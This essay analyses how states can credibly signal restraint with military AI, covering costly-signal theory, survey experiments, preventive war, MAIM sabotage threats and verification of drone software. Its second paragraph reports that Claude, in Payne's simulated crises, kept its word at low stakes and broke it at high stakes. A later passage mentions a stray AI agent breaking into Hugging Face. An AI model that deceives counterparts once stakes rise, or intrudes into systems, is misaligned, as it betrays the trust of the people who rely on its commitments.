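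In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for states to overcome deep distrust. One state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever its rival does, and invites the rival to respond with a concession of its own choosing. If the rival does, the next concession is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first state resists and then tries again. Throughout, the first state keeps enough force to retaliate against a nuclear attack. If two rival governments had drone fleets, one might announce that its drones will stay 50 kilometres from the other's coast for 90 days, which the other could check by radar.

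Under Kydd's model, a step like this may be too small to prove much, but several together might. Suppose every security seeker would take each step, and 80 per cent of expansionists would copy it. If expansionists decided independently each time, seven steps in a row would raise trust from one third to above two thirds. But a patient expansionist might decide at the start to copy every step until the stakes were high enough, as Claude appeared to do in Payne's simulated crises when it kept its word at low stakes and broke it at higher ones. Seven small steps would then be no stronger evidence than one. So the steps have to grow until they require an expansionist to give up something it would not sacrifice merely to keep pretending.

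### What people believe in experiments

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired participants at random and told each one whether to play a security seeker or an expansionist and how likely the partner was to be a security seeker. The participants played the two-round game for small sums of money, producing 8,046 observations.

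The players behaved much as the model predicts, though the effects were weaker. Security seekers sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were smallest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were largest. Players also trusted a partner more after a riskier act of cooperation. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

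Even then, cooperation often failed. When players began with a one in three chance that their partner was a security seeker, 60 to 80 per cent of pairs of security seekers ended in conflict at middling stakes, where the model predicts that good signals should be available. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and players knew the payoffs and knew that their partner's moves were deliberate. But students playing for a dollar a round had less reason than governments to study their partners carefully.

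Quek compared the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They learned how much the signal cost X, on a scale from 0 to 10, and which kind of cost it was. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. These were the average ratings:

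| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat significantly more believable than a cost of 0 for every kind of cost except installment costs. A cost of 2 helped only for reducible costs. Fearon suspected that a half-hearted signal might backfire by revealing how little cost the sender would accept. The slightly lower ratings at a cost of 2 fit that idea, but none of the three drops is statistically significant.

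The advantage of reducible costs is less clear than it looks. A signal that costs 0 is free whatever its kind, but average ratings for such signals ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, depending only on how Quek described them. That difference is larger than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. X also got back everything it had paid if it carried out the threat, whereas a government could expect to recover far less of what it spent on building interpretable software.

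These experiments also tested threats, so promises of restraint need a separate test. A large payment behind a threat shows that the sender badly wants the territory. A large payment behind a promise shows that the sender badly wants to be trusted, and it may have bad reasons for that. The results do suggest that cheap gestures may fail to impress ordinary readers.

### Reputation and power

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong state can more easily come back with new demands.

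In a March 2018 experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans was asked to imagine that China was demanding recognition of its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some participants read that China was the stronger military power in the region, others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over a different group of islands, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

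China's record of restraint raised belief in its assurances by 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Greater Chinese power lowered that belief by 0.18 points and raised belief in China's threats by 0.40. The record of restraint did not make the threats less believable, which offers some reassurance to officials who fear that restraint looks like weakness. The record also reduced participants' willingness to resist the demand by about 13 per cent. Its effect on belief in China's assurances was modest, though, explaining only about 2 per cent of the variation.

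A state that had pressed Vietnam for more had also behaved more aggressively, so participants may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken agreement. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) separated the two in an experiment with 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Every participant read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half were also told that this could count as a breach of the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

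After hearing about the breach, Americans lost more trust in China, a rival, than in Japan, an ally, for much the same conduct. Belief in China's future commitments fell by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.16 points for Japan's. The share of people who said they were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan it fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

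If governments react in the same way, a state that breaks a promise about autonomous weapons would mainly lose the trust of rivals, who may not have trusted it much anyway, while its allies would forgive it. Breaking the promise may also damage belief in the state's word more than willingness to deal with it. Takei found weaker effects on other measures, such as willingness to work with the government concerned, and no sign that China was penalized more than Japan on those measures.

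Evidence is mixed on whether the public punishes leaders who break a promise of restraint. Takei cites a 2015 experiment in which Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, but Takei and Phil Paolino failed to replicate the result in 2023. For the promise to be believable, the rival must also expect the punishment. In *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, participants expected a foreign leader who backed down from a threat to face disapproval at home, and about as much in a dictatorship as in a democracy. An authoritarian government may therefore be able to convince foreigners that it is bound by its word, at least when it makes a threat.

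### Readers who have already made up their minds

These calculations all depend on a rival reading the signal roughly as the sender intends. Jervis argued that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe. In 1956, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. The political scientist Ole Holsti later studied how John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, saw the Soviet Union. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and remarked that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. A government that reads a rival's disarmament this way will see danger whether the rival's forces grow or shrink.

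Such a reader may be rational. If Dulles thought that a hostile Soviet Union would have made the same cut to save money, then m was close to 1 and he could learn almost nothing from the cut. Very low initial trust has a similar effect. A government that puts the chance that its rival is a security seeker at 5 per cent will raise it to only about 34 per cent after a signal that every security seeker and one in ten expansionists would send. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise it to 84 per cent. The remedy in this case is more signals that can't be explained by a need for money or a shortage of soldiers.

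Bias is harder to overcome. People often attribute a rival's bad conduct to its character and an ally's to its circumstances, which is why Takei expects Americans to forgive Japan more easily than China. A suspicious observer can also attribute a rival's restraint to pressure or weakness. The laboratory results suggest that this distrust is strong but not absolute, since players at Purdue did respond to riskier signals, though too few went on to cooperate.

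Jervis thought that beliefs could change. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he proposed that people explain away contrary information more easily when it arrives bit by bit than all at once. If he is right, a hostile rival can easily dismiss Osgood's small steps one at a time, and a state may do better to combine them into a single large concession, as Gorbachev's cuts of the late 1980s may suggest. But large concessions are the ones a frightened security seeker is least willing to make. A compromise is to announce a series of steps together, with dates, and carry them out one after another. The rival can then see the pattern, and the sender does not take the full risk on the first day.

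CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may weigh the costs of signalling differently from governments. If a defence ministry promises restraint while a company in the same country advertises fully autonomous drones, foreign observers have to decide which to believe. CSET also notes that signals can have costs the sender did not want. When the United States presents its AI policy as a defence of democratic values, it may alienate partners that do not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy.

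Accidents are the most damaging unintended signals. Suppose a government believes there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is a security seeker rather than an expansionist. It expects a security seeker's drones to stray over the border in one year out of ten, and an expansionist's to cross in four years out of ten. If a drone crosses this year, the government's estimate that its rival is a security seeker falls to one third, whereas a year without a crossing would have raised it only to three quarters. After the crossing, it takes four years in a row without another to bring the estimate back above two thirds.

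A state with reliable machines loses less of its reputation this way, since its drones stray less often. An explanation can also help if the rival can check it, for instance against flight logs. CSET recommends practising signals in exercises and in talks with competitors as well as allies. The two governments with drone fleets could use such talks to agree in advance what evidence each would want to see after a stray flight.

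## Whether a promise survives a large gain in power

Flight logs and years of good conduct are better evidence of what a rival wants now than of what it will do once it has a far stronger force. A state may promise restraint sincerely and later find that keeping the promise is no longer in its interest. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so each has to judge whether the other will still have a reason to keep its word.

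Suppose the two governments with drone fleets both claim a gas field that will yield 100 this year and 100 next year, and then run dry. A war would settle who owns it but destroy a fifth of its value. The first government has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 0.8 × 160, or 128, from fighting now. But its rival is building an automated fleet that will cut that chance to 10 per cent by next year. The first government could then expect only 0.1 × 80, or 8, from a war, and the rival would not need to offer it more. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's gas, the first government would get only 108 in total, so it attacks now because it expects 128 from fighting.

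Both sides would have done better than war if the rival could have bound itself to hand over 65 a year. The first government would have got 130 instead of 128, and the rival 70 instead of 32. The obstacle is the size and speed of the change. If the new fleet cut the first government's chance of winning only to 50 per cent, the rival would still have to offer 40 next year. Peace could then give the first government as much as 140, more than it expects from war.

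A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to fighting, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that such a war can happen even if neither side is uncertain about the other. He also warned against assuming that better information always favours peace. Britain became more willing to fight in the 1930s as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler.

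### How large the advantage might be

Military AI raises this fear because some people expect it to change the balance of power very quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many places but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might gain this advantage through next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear even nuclear weapons, perhaps because its AI could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher. The prospect of a rival's monopoly has led people to consider preventive attack before. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered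 crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts on practical grounds that AI could disarm a nuclear power. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without a rehearsal against the real target. The defender could add decoys, choose its routes at random, or hide weapons inside the attacker's country in advance. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Vaynman and Volpe expect the gap between the leading powers to be too short, and its extent too uncertain, for either to exploit.

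Historical evidence partly supports the doubters. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war "exceedingly rare". But new weapons can change the balance of power faster than economic growth does, and a government may attack to prevent an advantage that would never have arrived. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear such an advantage, while stressing that the advantage may be technically impossible.

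### A promise made before the advantage arrives

In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either a security seeker or an expansionist, and only it knows which. It first chooses a signal that reduces its own payoff by m. (In the previous section m stood for a share of expansionists.) Its rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If the rival waits, the first state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If it does not exploit it, both get 0. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An expansionist gains V_D from exploiting the rival, while a security seeker gains nothing.

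Let c be 20, V_B 100 and V_D 60. Suppose the first state ties its hands, so that it loses m only if it exploits its advantage. If m is 50, an expansionist would still gain 10 (60 − 50) by breaking its promise, so it breaks it. If m is 70, it would lose 10, so it keeps its promise. In general, tying hands restrains an expansionist only if m is at least V_D. Both kinds of state then make the promise, so the rival cannot tell them apart, but it can safely wait because neither will attack.

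The promise changes what an expansionist state does, but it doesn't reveal that the state is expansionist. No promise of this kind can do so in the basic model, because an expansionist also wants to avoid a preventive war and can decide later whether to break its word. Patell and Guest find an exception if an expansionist would be worse off leaving its advantage unused, for instance because the rival might catch up. If it would be worse off by at least c, and the penalty is at least V_D + c (80 in the example), it would rather fight at once than make the promise.

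Sunk costs, like an equal fee, cannot separate the two kinds of state. A security seeker would pay up to 20 to avoid a preventive war, but an expansionist would pay up to 80, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 60. Having paid does not reduce the expansionist's reason to exploit its advantage. Installment costs fail too, because in the model a state cannot avoid them. Even if it could stop paying, and stopping warned its rival, the warning may come only after the state has its advantage.

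The remaining problem is making the penalty large enough. Governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, which is why restraint can last in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A state that has become dominant may no longer need those dealings. If AI has also made it vastly richer, a fine that once looked ruinous may be trivial. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a state that could prosper by outgrowing its rivals would lose something by ruling them as a tyrant. But they doubt that this loss would be enough by itself.

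### When intentions change

Even a rival that is certain it faces a security seeker today may worry about the next government. Let p be the probability that a security seeker turns expansionist before its advantage arrives. Waiting then costs the rival pV_B on average, while a preventive war costs c. The rival waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

If c is 20 and V_B is 100, the limit is 20 per cent. The rival can accept less risk of a change when it has more to lose.

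Doubts about present and future intentions add up. If the rival sees a 10 per cent chance that the state is already expansionist, and a 15 per cent chance that a security seeker will later become expansionist, the total chance of facing an expansionist is 23.5 per cent, which is over the limit. Small yearly risks add up too. If a security seeker has a 3 per cent chance of turning expansionist each year, the total risk passes 20 per cent in the eighth year.

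Patell and Guest present this limit as a way tied hands can fail, but if the penalty m is at least V_D, leaders who turn expansionist still do better by keeping the promise. The rival has to worry about leaders who want dominance more than anyone expected when the two sides agreed on the penalty. A large gain in power might itself produce such leaders, and nobody in government today has had power on that scale.

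The rival is easier to reassure if it also doubts that the decisive advantage will ever arrive. If it sees only a one in four chance of that advantage, it will wait even if it puts the chance of facing an expansionist as high as 80 per cent. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty is more realistic than the certainty their model assumes, which makes them more hopeful about restraint. If the rival also expects to catch up within a few years, the promise only has to last until then.

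A state can make its promise less dependent on one leader by requiring others to agree before it attacks. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, but the wording of such a law would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by machines that was over in an afternoon might meet neither condition.

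### Three ways to make breaking the promise harder

Patell and Guest sketch more drastic measures for cases where ordinary penalties are too weak. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are not sure it should.

The first is escrow, a reducible cost in which a third party holds something valuable that the state loses if it breaks its promise. But if the state gets everything back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack afterwards. The state could instead keep a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the owner attacked. The chips might become too small a share of the owner's wealth to deter an attack, and Patell and Guest even consider using historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more abundant. A dominant state might also take its property back by force,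 although it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time, before the host could destroy what it held.

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another device, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that nobody could remove the restriction and that the state had no large stock of ordinary weapons. The shield would also have to recognise an attack correctly. Its owner might feed it false evidence of an attack to strike first, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep the shield locked. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a border only has to detect its location, which is easier than recognising an attack. That restriction would suit the two governments' drones better than a rule against striking first, provided each could check that the other had not changed the software.

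Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by disabling some of the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A machine that imposed the penalty without a vote would be harder for a dominant state to block. But a false alarm could disarm an innocent country, and an enemy would have a reason to cause one. The dominant state might also build new systems that the mechanism did not cover.

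### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather rely on deterrence than on promises. They reject a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They want states to threaten to disable any project that could produce a strategic monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would start with espionage and covert tampering, for instance with a model's training data. It could then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, to missile strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the threat alone might deter governments from provocative projects.

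The great attraction of this approach is that a state does not have to believe that its rival, or the rival's next leader, has good intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state could not easily protect its largest data centres, since burying them would take years and saboteurs could interfere during construction. But under Patell and Guest's model, a rival is harder to reassure when it would lose little by sabotaging a project. If the rival would lose 5 instead of 20 by stopping the project, the highest risk of hostile intentions that it will accept falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. It will attack more readily, and its losses will stay small only if the victim does not retaliate.

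Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden, and that small attacks can grow into large ones. Training runs fail unpredictably, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a useful way to hide sabotage. The same unpredictability could lead a nervous government to blame a rival for an ordinary failure. A stray AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face might also look like the start of a hacking campaign.

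Deterrence by sabotage also requires some reassurance, because a government has little reason to abandon a dangerous project if it thinks its rival will attack its ordinary data centres anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and recommend inspections to distinguish threatening projects from everyday services. They also want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, comparable to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. But Mueller notes that a state cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival.

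In a later article, Hendrycks and Khoja claimed that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks how states could deliberately build trust. Their own results show that doing so would take a lot when a decisive advantage is certain, and they claim only that restraint should be compared with the alternatives. Threatening sabotage seems more useful against a project that would make its owner dominant, while reassurance seems more likely to work when the feared advantage is small or doubtful.

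### Drones and hacking tools

A better drone fleet usually gives only a small advantage. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to bring more gains of this kind. Such gains can decide who holds disputed territory without threatening the survival of a nuclear power. Rivals also have time to respond, because a new idea has to go through design, production and training before it changes a battle. Fearon guesses that better targeting will help defenders more than attackers, who have to cross open ground.

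These smaller stakes weaken the case for preventive war. If the rival would lose only 25 from the other side's lead, and would still lose 20 from a preventive war, it waits as long as the risk of hostile intentions is no more than 80 per cent. If it would lose less than 20 from the lead, it never attacks to prevent it. The penalty for a broken promise can also be smaller. An expansionist that stood to gain only 10 would keep its word if it expected to lose at least 10 in trade or reputation, and its neighbours would still be strong enough to impose that loss. Sunk costs remain useless as signals, because this expansionist would accept up to 30 in such costs to avoid a preventive war, while a security seeker would still accept only 20.

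The arms race is harder to stop than preventive war, because the rival can protect itself by building its own drones. Suppose this costs it 5 and prevents the loss of 25. By the same reasoning, it will forgo the drones only if it thinks the risk of hostile intentions is no more than 5/25, or 20 per cent. This is the same limit as for preventive war in the example of a decisive advantage. A long race could also become a reason to fight, since Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

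Hacking tools can come closer to the pessimistic case. A state that could remove all its rival's intrusions from its own networks and disable the rival's command systems would briefly have a large advantage, and would be under pressure to use it before the rival found and repaired the weaknesses. But if both sides have broken into each other's military networks, neither can be sure that its own systems will work, which Fearon thinks might make both a little more cautious.

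Drones could create the same pressure in a crisis, even if neither side can stay ahead for long. Powell traces pre-emptive attacks to the same mechanism as preventive war, because a successful first strike is a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose the two governments are dividing 100 from the gas field equally, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If the side that strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 56 from attacking, more than its peaceful share of 50. Neither can then trust the other to wait. If the chance were only 60 per cent, it could expect 48, so neither would gain by striking first. Each government can reduce the other's incentive to strike first, without promising anything, by spreading its drones over more bases and keeping spare communication links.

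## Measures that could signal restraint, and how a rival could check them

Spreading drones over more bases makes a first strike less tempting, but it does not show a rival what the drones are for. Governments can try to make their intentions clearer through confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that do not limit arms. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, is the main catalogue of such measures for military AI. The table includes most of the paper's proposals, along with stricter limits on weapons and hacking.

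| Measure | What the rival sees | Kind of cost | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules on testing and human approval | The text, and perhaps test ranges and staff | Tied hands, plus a sunk cost if the state builds test facilities | Waive the rules in secret |
| Limits on area, time and targets | Where craft go and how long they stay, but targets only after an attack | Installment cost, as the state forgoes patrols or attacks | Obey until the day of an attack |
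| Marking of autonomous craft | Paint, lights or a radio signal | Almost none | Use the wrong mark |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous systems | How craft behave when they meet | Tied hands | Load different software for a war |
| People in charge of nuclear launches | Official statements, and whether bombers carry crews | Tied hands, at little cost to a state that never wanted automation | Hide an automatic trigger |
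| Hospitals, power grids and nuclear command off limits to hacking | Only the intrusions it finds in its own networks | Tied hands, plus an installment cost in lost access | Hide better, or use criminals |
| Notice of incidents | The notice and the evidence behind it | Sunk cost, as the state exposes its own failure | Call a deliberate attack an accident |

### Rules, zones and markings

A defence ministry can publish how it tests AI weapons without revealing what the weapons can do. The United States takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to hold strict reviews without releasing its own. A foreign reader of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons can see the rules but not whether officers follow them. The reader learns more from test ranges, the number of testers and the time a weapon spends in trials. CNAS adds that published rules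 also help officials who want more testing, who can cite them when they argue for it.

If a rival copies good tests, its weapons will work better. A government should welcome that if it mainly fears an accidental war, but it may prefer its rival's weapons to be unreliable if it mainly fears a planned attack.

Limits on where weapons may go are much easier to check than software settings if they cover all armed drones. Radar can show that a drone is in a forbidden zone, but not whether a person is flying it, so a ban on only autonomous drones would be as hard to check as the software setting itself. A ban on all armed drones also requires each side to give up piloted drones that it considers safe, but its rival can see that it has done so.

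Such a zone can be useful even to a government that doesn't believe the other side's promise to respect it. If both sides keep armed drones 50 kilometres from each other's coast, a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to reach the coast, so the defender would have that much warning even if the other side broke its promise on the first day of a war. Against a drone flying at 800 kilometres an hour, the warning would shrink to less than four minutes.

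Agreeing on which areas should be off-limits to drones is harder. Clashes are most likely in disputed territory, where a government that withdraws its drones may seem to weaken its claim. CNAS expects off-limits areas to work best where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

A rival can also time how long a drone stays in the air, but not how long its automatic mode has been on. It can't tell which targets the software accepts until the weapon attacks something. Some limits on targets can be easier to see if they are built into the hardware. An automatic interceptor that lacks the range to reach the rival's coast is more reassuring than a long-range missile programmed not to go there.

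Marks on autonomous craft are easy to fake. A fighter pilot who tips a wing lets the other pilot see real missiles, but a light that means "autonomous" doesn't show what software is running. A navy could put the light on a piloted boat to keep rivals at a distance, or leave it off an autonomous boat to let them come close. Honest marks can mislead too, since many systems change modes during a mission, and operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own machines. CNAS mentions a more reliable option, which is to reserve certain types of craft for certain behaviour, as armed forces do when only some of their aircraft can carry nuclear weapons.

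### When machines meet

Horowitz and Scharre also propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their other model is prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century onwards. It set out which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat their crews. Captains needed such rules because they spent long periods out of reach of their governments, as an autonomous boat may today.

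Rules for encounters avoid much of the problem of hidden software because a rival can watch what a machine does without reading its code. The rules might set a minimum distance or require a craft to turn away after a warning. They might also require autonomous craft to fire only at someone who has fired at them. If both sides obeyed, only a sensor error could start an exchange of fire. A government could announce on its own that it will follow such a rule and advise others to do the same.

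A rival can learn a good deal about how autonomous weapons behave in peacetime by watching them. Suppose drones with aggressive software would break the rules in one encounter out of 20, while drones with restrained software never would. The aggressive drones would have about an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 encounters without a breach (0.95⁵⁰). After 50 clean encounters, a rival that began with even odds would therefore be about 93 per cent sure that the drones it had met ran the restrained software. It would still not know what software their owner planned to load in a war.

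Rules also break down when obeying them becomes too dangerous. In the First World War, submarines could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack and led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A shoot-second rule could fail for the same reason. Signing an agreement also doesn't ensure that crews follow it. The United States and China agreed on measures for air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued. A rule still gives the victim of an incident a specific violation to complain about. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules for "naming and shaming" the offender.

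### Nuclear launches and forbidden targets

CNAS suggests that states promise to leave every nuclear launch decision to people and to put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines meant to return to base. The first promise would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly had a partly automated one called Perimeter.

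Leaders who are sure that a dead hand will retaliate even if they die have less need to launch on an uncertain warning. States that fear losing their forces in a first strike are therefore the most likely to want a dead hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that countries confident of being able to strike back have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces. A rival that wants a fearful state to keep people in charge could help by not threatening the forces that state would use to retaliate.

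A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is hard to check, but being deceived may do little harm. Horowitz and Scharre reason that most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in control, and a state that wants human control for its own sake does not need proof that others have it. The promise therefore reveals little about a state's wider intentions, since even expansionist states want to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake.

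The promise would also still allow machines to supply the information people act on. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an online security magazine, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had written and that turned out to be false. A person in charge of the launch is a weaker safeguard if they believe such a report.

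An obvious way to signal restraint in hacking is to promise to leave some targets alone. CSET's *Summary of "Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage"* recommends restraint in offensive operations that use AI or target a rival's AI systems. One reason is that a state that finds an intruder in such a system may doubt that its most important forces would survive an attack, and deliberately escalate. This concern applies especially to nuclear command. Hospitals and power grids are also candidates because attacking them harms civilians and is hard for any government to ignore.

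A state can check a rival's promise not to break into systems such as hospitals and nuclear command networks by searching its own networks, without the rival's help. A clean search is stronger evidence if investigators are good at finding intrusions and a cheating rival would have made many of them. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to have kept its word or to have broken into five hospitals, and its investigators have a 30 per cent chance of finding each intrusion. If the rival had broken in, they would miss all five intrusions about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), so a clean search raises the government's confidence that the rival kept its word from 50 to about 86 per cent. If a cheating rival would have broken into only one system, such as the nuclear command network, where a breach would matter most, a clean search raises that confidence only to about 59 per cent.

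### Why inspectors are unwelcome

Few states open their bases and laboratories to inspectors, even when they have nothing to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to what they call the trade-off between transparency and security. The inspecting state needs a good enough chance of catching a breach, but if its inspectors learn too much, it may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

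A simplified version of their model, which leaves out the discount on future rounds, shows how much transparency an agreement needs. In this example, a government has promised not to build an automated fleet. In any year, secret work would reduce its payoff by 1 and have a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would leave the government 65 better off than being caught, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 65 − 1, or 12. Keeping the agreement leaves it 20 better off than being caught. If it cheats, it loses that 20 when the fleet appears or when the rival discovers the work before it is finished. If the chance of discovery is t, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8t) × 20. This reaches 12 when t is one half, so the rival must have at least an even chance of discovering unfinished work for the agreement to hold.

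Satellites and spies may not provide those odds when the forbidden item is software. Inspectors at the drone bases might, but they would also learn where the drones are, how many work and how operators communicate with them. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 50 to the inspecting state, and an attack without this information is worth 45. If what the inspectors learn raises the value of an attack to 55, the state gains more by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

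Coe and Vaynman trace the same problem through three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. In the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor from outside. Together these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

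Inspections close enough to verify compliance can also expose unrelated secrets, and this trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology has narrow uses, so states could accept intensive inspections. Drones and cyberweapons are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are also hard to distinguish. States reached agreements on almost no technologies of this kind.

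If a government showed a rival how a hacking tool works, perhaps to prove that it cannot harm hospitals, the rival would repair the weakness the tool depends on. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that robust agreements against making cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile the weapons in secret. The victim of a breach may also withhold its evidence, because publishing it could show the intruder how to avoid detection next time.

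AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, finds that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a fragile political choice. These agreements may suit promises that governments want to keep anyway, such as human control of nuclear launches. They are much weaker when a state can gain by racing in secret, because late detection can undo cooperation even between states that deal with each other repeatedly.

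### Checking a weapon

Harack and colleagues estimate that states could check compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. They describe three things a state might try to prove about a drone.

A state could show that the AI on an armed drone has no connection to the trigger. CSET's *AI Verification* describes inspections that look for AI chips and trace which parts of a weapon they control. A drone might pass this inspection and still receive the order to fire by radio from a computer elsewhere. That would get around a rule against AI control of the trigger, but the drone would then depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam.

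The state could instead show that the drone's processor, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy. A hardware limit is harder to reverse than a software setting, but it makes the drone worse. It also becomes less convincing as programmers find ways to do more with small processors.

The third option is to show that the drone runs an approved program. Inspectors would test the program and record its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the code. They could later compare it with the hash of the program on the drone. CSET adds that a monitor could keep checking the drone after the inspection by measuring the electromagnetic signals that leak from its electronics. However, giving somebody physical access to examine the program may also let them steal it.

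A state can also change the program after the inspectors leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Random sampling can catch a state that leaves the altered program in place. If a tenth of a large fleet has been altered, inspectors who examine 30 drones at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. But if the inspectors need a day to arrive and the state can reinstall the approved program in an hour, they will find nothing.

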